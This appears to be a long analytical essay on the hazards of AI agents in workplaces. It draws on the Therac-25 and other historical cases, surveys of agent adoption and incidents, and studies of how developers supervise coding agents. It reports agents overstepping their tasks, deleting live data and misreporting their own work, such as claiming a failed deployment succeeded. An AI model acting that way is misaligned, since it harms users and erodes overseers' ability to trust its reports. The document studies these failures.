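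The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. The Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks, called interlocks, to prevent the beam from firing in that state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. A safety analysis in 1983 left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

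The first known Therac-25 overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, when a normal dose is about 200. He asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the beam could come on without the magnets that spread it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

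The second overdose came seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, four times in all. Operators routinely did this. One therapist elsewhere reported about 40 low-dose warnings on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had stopped reacting to them. AECL suspected a faulty switch in the turntable. It couldn't reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

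That claim made the third overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had ruled out an overdose because of AECL's figure. In February 1986 AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the burn and that there were apparently no similar cases. By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton and faced a lawsuit over the one in Marietta.

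The decisive evidence came from Tyler, Texas, where the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a serious accident rate of up to 0.6% per patient. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so she pressed "P" to continue. Because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, she learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock.

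The same operator made the same correction on 11 April, and the machine injured a second patient. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, stopped using the machine and asked the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. After much practice, they could produce the error message at will. Leveson and Turner report that an AECL engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

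The Therac-25 took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator changed the treatment type in that time, the turntable moved to match the new choice, but the beam kept the settings for the old one. A patient could therefore receive the strong X-ray current without the target in place. Only operators with enough practice to type quickly were likely to trigger the fault, so slow, careful testing would miss it.

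The Therac-20 contained the same error. At a teaching centre in Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week, and the staff had treated this as a nuisance since they bought the machine. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist found that the students' unusual corrections were setting off the error and that the protective circuits were stopping the beam, so the blown fuses had been near misses. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the error was lethal in the Therac-25 because that machine lacked the Therac-20's interlocks.

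AECL first responded to the Tyler overdoses by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the key used for corrections and tape its switch open. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 but let hospitals keep using it during the repairs. In January 1987 a different error caused another overdose in Yakima. A counter that could hold only the values 0 to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

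In February, American and Canadian regulators then told hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and routine use resumed in August. AECL agreed to add interlocks independent of the software and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, after the second overdose. AECL expected to keep fitting further improvements until early 1990. Three of the six patients died from their injuries. The full cause of the first three accidents remains uncertain. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, adds that no official investigation took place, so little is known about how AECL managed its software.

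### What made action slow

| Case | First warning | Main action | Interval | Time before harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | Ban on the last type, 1999 | 101 years | 5 to 40 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 74 years | Years, and invisible in one child |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 1959, for nerve damage | Withdrawal, 1961 | 2 years | Months, until birth |
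| Therac-25 | June 1985 | Halt to routine use, February 1987 | 20 months | Minutes to months |

People acted sooner on harms that appeared sooner, though the intervals depend on which events one chooses. For leaded petrol, the interval is 51 years instead of 74 if counted from Clark's warning to the first American limits. Delayed harm also can't fully explain slow action, since the Therac-25 stayed in use even though several patients felt a burn immediately. Its manufacturer received the complaints but denied that the machine was responsible, and each hospital knew only of its own case. The people who eventually established the causes mostly worked outside the manufacturers and had evidence that others lacked, such as old ice for comparison or an operator's memory of which keys she had pressed.

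### How writers on AI have used history

On 18 June 2019, Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos in a talk at Harvard Medical School's precision medicine conference in Boston (Mathias, 2019, *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*). He called machine learning "all over the place, even though at no point did you explicitly install it", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard internet research centre he directed. He added that it might have hidden bad effects that people would regret once it was too hard to remove.

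He was talking about medical AI, years before organisations used today's agents, and one of his worries was how easily people could trick such systems. He later made the comparison conditional. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a later article, AI in health care could resemble asbestos if "done wrong". The remark was a warning about hidden dependence and late discovery, which he develops further in his idea of intellectual debt, and not evidence that the harm exists.

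Zittrain was also a senior adviser on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which discusses such cases at greater length and draws lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet. The report responded to Governor Gavin Newsom's request for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill.

Tobacco companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns that stressed doubt. Their 1998 settlement with American states required them to pay $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. A report commissioned by an oil industry association in 1968 linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. Oil companies later modelled global warming fairly accurately while publicly calling such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should draw on companies' expertise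 but have outsiders check their claims.

They also caution that they do not mean the comparison to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, or that AI will develop in the same way. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety policies, and that only time will show whether the companies keep to them. The cases therefore support independent checks as a safeguard against a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show that any AI company is hiding evidence.

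The internet case in the same work is closer to the problems of agents. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the computers on the internet, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that designers had built the network for a small, trusted community, and that its weaknesses remained after businesses came to depend on it. A firm that connects an agent to old internal systems may have a similar problem, because the people who set up those systems expected only trusted colleagues to use them.

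*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, and considers a common objection to historical analogies, that the technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply useful concepts, and that we can learn from why an old policy would fail for AI. This defence works for analogies that suggest what to look for, but it is much weaker for predictions, which require the two technologies to be alike in the ways that matter.

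### Comparing the cases with agents

Of the four cases, the Therac-25 most closely resembles sudden harm by agents. Its operators learned to press "P" for the same reason that Tarnfield's programmers learned to approve prompts: nearly every interruption they had seen was harmless. A separate test database at Tarnfield would have done the job of the Therac-20's protective circuits. But the safeguard has to be truly separate. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An agent that can edit its own permissions creates the same weakness.

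Most agents record their actions, which gives the people investigating them a large advantage over Hager. When hospitals asked for a printed record of what the Therac-25 had done, AECL said the computer had too little memory. Tarnfield's log could show within minutes that the agent had run the tests on the live database. A log is less useful when the action looks normal but the result is wrong. For example, the entry for the nightly stock count looks the same whether the agent counted bearings or boxes of bearings.

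Developers can also correct a model for every customer at once, whereas thalidomide remained on sale in Japan for ten months after Germany withdrew it. But AECL's first repair to the Therac-25 fixed the wrong thing, and the huge improvement the company announced gave the next hospital a reason to dismiss an injury. A developer that announces a fix before reproducing the failure could mislead its customers in the same way.

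Central updates also make evidence go out of date. A thalidomide tablet sold in 1961 contained the same drug as one sold in 1957, so doctors could combine cases from different years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an assessment of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. Suppose Tarnfield has 1,000 clean runs, 250 on each of four versions of an agent. If the versions might differ in any way, only the last 250 runs count towards the current one, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2% instead of 0.3%.

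New versions of an AI model can also spread much faster than any of the four products did. Only eleven Therac-25s were in use, which limited how many patients a fault could reach before somebody identified it. When thousands of firms rent the same model, a faulty update may reach all of them on the same day.

Leaded petrol is a better guide to harm that is too slow to show up in individual cases, such as programmers gradually losing skill. Once everyone uses agents, researchers may have no non-users for comparison, just as Kehoe's work lacked a comparison group that was unexposed to lead. For now, researchers are better placed than Patterson was, because they can still find people who work without agents and can randomly assign people to work with or without one, which would have been unethical with lead.

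The code an agent writes resembles asbestos in that it remains after a firm stops using the agent. Tarnfield could switch its agent off tomorrow, but the code it wrote would still be running, perhaps in places that nobody had recorded. The resemblance is limited, because most of that code may be good, and programmers can search and test it without releasing anything dangerous. Zittrain's point about things that nobody chose to install may apply more directly, because a firm can acquire an agent through an update to software it already uses, without going through a trial stage.

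The thalidomide case resembles agent failures that take an unusual and recognisable form. If agents at several firms deleted files in the same odd way after the same update, somebody who saw all the cases would soon suspect the update. Each firm might see only one case, so the developer, or a security researcher who hears from many firms, would have to make the connection, as Lenz did. Many agent errors are not distinctive in this way. A clerk could also send a letter to the wrong address or enter the wrong quantity, so colleagues may put the error down to ordinary carelessness.

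### The bias in choosing disasters

Writers chose these four products as examples because they did serious harm, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they are. In a hypothetical set of 200 new technologies, ten turn out to do serious harm. Critics warn about all ten and about 90 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies the ten harmful technologies will find an early warning every time. But someone who hears one of these warnings before the outcome is known should put the chance of serious harm at 10 in 100.

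Acting on a false warning also does harm. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it after hundreds of lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Later studies found no increase in defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Pregnant women in the United States went without a useful medicine for 30 years, partly because thalidomide had made the accusation so believable.

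False alarms may still be rarer than critics of regulation think. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and accepted only four as real false alarms. Their review has its own selection problem. It started from cases already called false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all early warnings turn out to be wrong.

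The California report includes shorter accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, which Bommasani and colleagues present as regulatory successes. These make its selection of cases more balanced. The researchers also say that they concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Cases chosen in these ways would not show how often a rule did more harm than good or addressed a danger that didn't exist.

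The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because it contains only the harms that somebody eventually recognised. A historian writing in 1960 would have had little reason to include leaded petrol, although it had been harming children for more than 30 years. Collections of past disasters therefore probably contain too many harms with a distinctive sign and too few harms like a small loss of skill. A fairer method would take a list of technologies or warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow every item on it.

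## What surveys show about adoption and reported failures

A survey can avoid the bias of studying only disasters, because researchers can choose the firms before anyone knows how their tools performed. The US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and asks each one to respond every 12 weeks for a year.

The Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of businesses said then that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau widened it to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The jump doesn't measure growth in AI use, because a garage that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered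 no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Ramp (2026), in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, argues that the old wording missed a lot of real use, and the jump supports this. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to companies, used business spending data to estimate adoption at 46.6% in January 2026. That figure may be too high for firms in general, because Ramp's customers may be keener than most on new software.

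### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78% of the labour force.

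These figures can all be right at once. Suppose a town has ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 410. The large firm and one small firm use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%. Those two firms employ 420 of the town's 500 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 84%. If 200 of those 420 use AI themselves, then 40% of the town's workers use it.

American firms are nearly as uneven in size. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 26.6% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56.2%. Large firms also use AI more often. Allen thinks these differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample are probably the main cause of the gap.

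Weighting explains less of the gap between 18% and 78% than the example suggests. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment and got 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the two surveys.

Estimates of AI use also vary widely across surveys of small businesses, where weighting by firm size matters much less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of graduates of its training programme for small-business owners did, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). In the Census survey, fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. Owners who sign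 up for a business course are probably unusual, and the Chamber lobbies for businesses that worry about AI laws.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI, although the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. An executive who asks a chatbot a few questions each week may answer yes for the whole firm. Allen suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean more substantial use, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report some AI use. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses responded to the Census survey during the winter of 2025–26, and the other 90% may use AI more or less than those that did.

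### The Census figures in 2026

Under the new question, use has grown slowly overall and faster among larger firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the national share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) charted the figures released on 22 October, averaged over six surveys. Use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99, the size range that includes Tarnfield.

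From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau also asked a longer set of questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. It asked which of 15 business functions used AI, which tasks workers did with it, what the firm had changed in order to use it and, if the firm didn't use AI, why not. The Bureau's article, the researchers' abstract and their poster mention no question about agents. The 2023 wording listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but that term usually means customer-service chatbots. These official figures therefore can't show whether a firm that uses AI has a clerk copying formulas from a chatbot or an agent with the password to a live database.

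Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI without the firm formally adopting it. This bears on hazards because such a firm has skipped the trial stage without knowing it.

### How many organisations use agents

Agents are much less common than AI in general. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had adopted "agentic AI". But 54% used AI features inside software they already had, a category that included the agents in QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program. An owner could therefore use an agent without counting it as agentic AI.

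The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people about their organisations' use of agents in May and June 2026. The resulting report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as a system that can take real actions, and can plan and carry out several steps of a job on its own. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

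The 595 respondents from large organisations weren't a random sample. McKinsey ran the survey online and, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* explains, weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, which doesn't correct for who chose to respond. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 40% would be about four points, and the rise would probably be more than noise. "Scaling" can also mean fairly limited use. Across all respondents, agents had most often reached that stage in IT, at 12%. An organisation among the 40% may use agents only on its IT help desk.

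Higher figures usually come from looser definitions and more enthusiastic respondents. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 57.3% of respondents had agents in production in late 2025. LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, left the survey open to the public for two weeks, and 63% of the 1,340 responses came from the technology industry. Its previous survey, *State of AI Agents* (2024), put the figure at 51%. For that survey, LangChain defined an agent as a system in which a language model decides the "control flow of an application". Under this definition, a program would count as an agent even if the model only chose which of two fixed replies to send.

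*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists four lower figures beside LangChain's: 24% from the research firm Forrester, 11% from Deloitte, 5% from Project NANDA at MIT and 2% from Capgemini. Solozobov attributes the spread to different thresholds for what counts as production. Capgemini's 2% comes from a survey of executives published in July 2025 and counts only agents in use at scale. Project NANDA's 5% comes from a report published the same month on generative AI in business, a wider category than agents. Solozobov doesn't give the survey wording or sample for the Forrester and Deloitte figures, so readers can't tell from his list alone why Forrester's is more than twice Deloitte's.

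| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Volunteers, mostly from technology | Any agent in production | 57% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff of organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff of smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | Small-business owners who use AI | Using "agentic AI" | 18% |
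| Capgemini, in Solozobov | Executives | Agents in use at scale | 2% |

Tarnfield, which has one agent that can issue refunds and publish code, would answer yes to LangChain's survey question and almost certainly no to Capgemini's. Its answer to McKinsey's would depend on whether the director considers one busy agent a pilot. The agent can delete the same orders whatever he answers, so a better question for someone studying hazards would be what the agent has permission to change.

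Definitions can vary even between surveys by the same sponsor. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) polled 500 American technology leaders in February about "autonomous AI", which it defined as systems able to perform any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In March it reported that 16% of consumers had used AI that acts without human intervention, which EY says includes self-driving taxis. Neither result helps to estimate how many firms use agents.

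### What teams do with agents in production

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents about how they run them. They recruited respondents mostly through professional networks and through events and an online course for agent builders. They kept only the answers about 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot, and they also interviewed 20 teams. All the survey questions were optional, so some of the percentages are based on few answers.

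Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these agents, 68% (41 systems) stop within about ten steps, and 47% stop within five. Stopping early helps because errors accumulate. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step job only 37%. Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so the true decline may be gentler. In a 100-step job, a person who checks after ten steps can also stop an error before the remaining 90 steps build on it.

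Only 31 respondents described how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% had people check the output, 52% had another model judge it and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. With so few answers, the margin of error on the 74% would be about 15 points even in a random sample. In interviews, several teams said they let a model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to an expert and had people check a random selection of the rest. These random checks can catch errors that the model confidently missed.

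Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given time in a given environment, and they call it the main obstacle to development. As evidence, they report that 38% of survey respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance also includes robustness and scalability, so the 38% overstates concern about reliability alone.

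The interviews are stronger evidence because the teams described what went wrong. Some spent months building a test set and relied on experts in the meantime. Agents made more errors on more complex tasks, especially those that combined different kinds of data. Older systems and their security rules limited what an agent could do or where a team could use it. Feedback could also be slow. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of errors through lost money or delays for patients, whereas a coding agent's work can be compiled and tested within minutes.

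Teams still got agents into production by restricting them. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The only agent free to explore worked in a sandbox, with strict checks on anything that left the sandbox. The study therefore mostly describes agents that people had made easier to trust. It leaves out agents that teams tried and abandoned, and it didn't count incidents. The university and industry researchers who ran it received gifts from Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and others. Several of these donors sell agents or services for agents.

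The fieldwork ended in November 2025, and the teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all of which now have successors. Large organisations also appear to have expanded their use of agents, according to the McKinsey figures, and Solozobov cites usage records in which Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled within months. Only a repeat of the survey with similar respondents could show whether and by how much teams have relaxed the ten-step limit.

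### What organisations report going wrong

EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents, working with the research firm Oxford Economics in July and August, and published the results on 3 December. Of these leaders, 99% reported at least one agent issue or near miss in the past 12 months that required correction or intervention. EY didn't measure severity and included wrong actions that were blocked before they had any effect, so Tarnfield's near miss and its later loss of every order would each have counted.

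A figure of 99% is also very weak evidence of how often agents fail. If an agent does n tasks a year and fails on a share p of them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 99% when the expected number of failures, n × p, is about 4.6. At Tarnfield's failure rate of 0.05%, that takes about 9,200 tasks a year. An organisation that runs a million tasks a year would reach it with about one failure in every 217,000 tasks. Both organisations would very probably answer yes, although one has a failure rate more than 100 times the other's. The respondents came from organisations with revenue or budgets of at least $250 million, so many of them probably run a great many tasks.

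EY's results on containment are more informative. Among organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% of a small group with better controls stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Combining the two groups suggests that at least one wrong action took effect at about 37% of the organisations. These actions could range from misfiling a document to making a large payment.

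The small group is the 6% of organisations, about 105, that reported being able to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. EY presents this as a link, not as proof that the controls work. Organisations with better controls may also have more money, more experience or simpler tasks, and EY didn't check whether the group's controls worked. The group was also more willing to trust agents with financial transactions without prior approval (54% compared with 33%), so its members may have more at stake when a control fails.

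Many organisations had already given agents substantial authority. In the same survey, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. EY asked executives at large organisations about authority, while Pan and colleagues asked builders about steps, and an agent can approve a contract in three steps. Comparing these figures with the cautious teams of 2025 therefore doesn't show that organisations loosened their limits within a year.

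The surveys also disagree about monitoring, mainly because they define it differently. LangChain found that 94% of respondents with agents in production had some way to observe what their agents did, while EY found that only 52% of organisations applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. Tarnfield's log of tool calls would count under LangChain's definition, even if nobody read it until the warehouse staff found no orders to pack. LangChain sells a product for observing agents, and EY sells advice on governance and risk, so both gain if readers decide that their own monitoring is inadequate. This interest may affect which questions each company asks and which result it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

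A firm that looks harder for errors will report more of them. Suppose agents make 100 errors a year at each of two firms, and one firm finds 80 while the other finds five. The careful firm will look 16 times worse in a survey, and a regulator who relied on the answers might investigate the wrong one. Vague survey categories add to the problem. In EY's February poll, 45% of technology executives reported a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data through AI tools that employees used without permission. Some of the suspected leaks may not have happened, and most of the tools may have been chatbots rather than agents.

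A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking each organisation about its worst incident of the year, including what it cost and who noticed it. The answers still wouldn't give a failure rate, because few executives could say from memory how many tasks their agents had done.

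## How people supervise agents at work

A company that makes an agent can record each time a customer approves or stops an action, so it doesn't have to rely on customers' memories. Anthropic studied such records from late 2025 and early 2026. It could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, but it saw only individual tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. Most of what it learned about supervision therefore comes from people using one product, Claude Code, to write software.

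### How supervision changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. New users used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

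The longest turns also grew longer. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Because the rise was steady and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that frequent users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work.

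New and experienced users may differ partly because they are different kinds of people, not just because experience changed their behavior. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that heavily may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start, and people whose early sessions went badly may have quit.

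Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds later data from about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 12 for users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task and about five for novices. A user who checks only at the end of a turn therefore often has ten or more actions to review.

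### Trust or worn-down attention

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Users rarely need to interrupt an agent when they approve every step, but once they let it run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, they have learned which actions need no attention and now focus on the ones that do.

The other reading is that people got tired of approving permission prompts. Anthropic's own post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The post introduces a feature that replaces most prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in both readings, since the first makes greater autonomy look safe and the second makes prompts look like a poor safeguard.

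Users could approve 93% of requests whether or not they read them. Suppose a Tarnfield programmer answers 1,000 prompts, five of them for something dangerous, and refuses 70. If he reads every request, all five may be among the 70. If he has stopped reading and refuses 7% at random, he has about a 70% chance of approving all five. The 93% figure also excludes requests that users have set to be approved automatically. According to Anthropic, many users who otherwise approve actions by hand have set up blanket rules, such as one that allows any shell command.

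The higher interruption rate shows that experienced users are monitoring their agents, but not necessarily for danger. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have done that. In the records of other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

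Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their habits in August and September, after discarding 380 other submissions, mostly because they were completed implausibly fast. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Some were selective about this. Only 21% often did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet and outside services.

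Other answers fit the trust interpretation less well. Wu and colleagues found no link between how much autonomy developers gave agents and their use of safeguards, and developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve requests with less review. If these developers had moved their supervision elsewhere, they should have used more safeguards or reviewed the remaining requests more closely. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about actions, either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

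Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. This pattern resembles the normalisation of deviance, though a single survey can't show whether people became less careful after hearing of an incident or were already less careful.

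To tell whether trust or tiredness explains the change, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and sort the requests by how dangerous they were. If trust explains it, experienced users should approve harmless requests more quickly but refuse dangerous ones as often as before. If tiredness explains it, they should refuse fewer dangerous requests late in a long day and recover by the next morning, because trust built up over months doesn't vanish overnight. Dangerous requests are rare, so a firm might have to plant fake ones that do nothing when approved.

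*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. This suggests that approval prompts often fail as a safeguard even when people know that supervision is their job, but a simulated day can't show how attention changes over months of real work.

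### When developers check and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them to. Because the jobs were small, they could usually wait and check the result.

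How closely developers checked the agent's work depended on the task. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This supports the trust explanation, since both matched their effort to how serious an error would be.

But reviewing everything was tiring. Code that developers hadn't written was slow to read, and after asking the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used shortcuts to cope. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. Some relied on passing tests, and some skimmed the code or the agent's summary. Tarnfield's lost orders show how relying on tests can fail. The tests might all have passed while erasing the live database,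 and a programmer who read only the results would have been satisfied.

Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One said he had to believe what it told him about a software library he had never used. Another released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Their position resembles that of Bainbridge's operator, who can judge only whether a computer's decisions seem acceptable. People may therefore be least effective at checking an agent's work when the subject is unfamiliar to them.

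Deadlines make shortcuts more attractive. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on time pressure, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the possible consequences of an error. One developer in the interviews said that checking every step wasn't workable when he had to move fast, so he wrote detailed specifications for the agent to follow instead. A firm could measure the effect of a deadline by comparing the share of risky requests its programmers refuse in the week before a release with the share they refuse in a quiet week.

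Users may also choose to check less often. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. However, 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Some developers automate part of the supervision, including one in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) who had set up monitors to detect agents that got stuck.

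Both sets of interviews, like the surveys, rely on what people say they do. The 2025 interviews are also the most likely to be out of date, because developers who gave agents small jobs then may now leave them running for much longer.

### What users had to correct

Session logs can show which agent mistakes people caught. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects, using logs that developers had published or agreed to share. It counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model picked out 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the evidence supported. Two experts checked a random 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

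An episode could belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a small database change into a full migration | 38% |
| Misread what the user wanted | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | Claimed that a failed deployment had succeeded | 23% |
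| Wrote faulty code | Broke a feature that had worked before | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | Blamed stored temporary files for a fault in one source file | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed code when the user had only asked a question | 10% |
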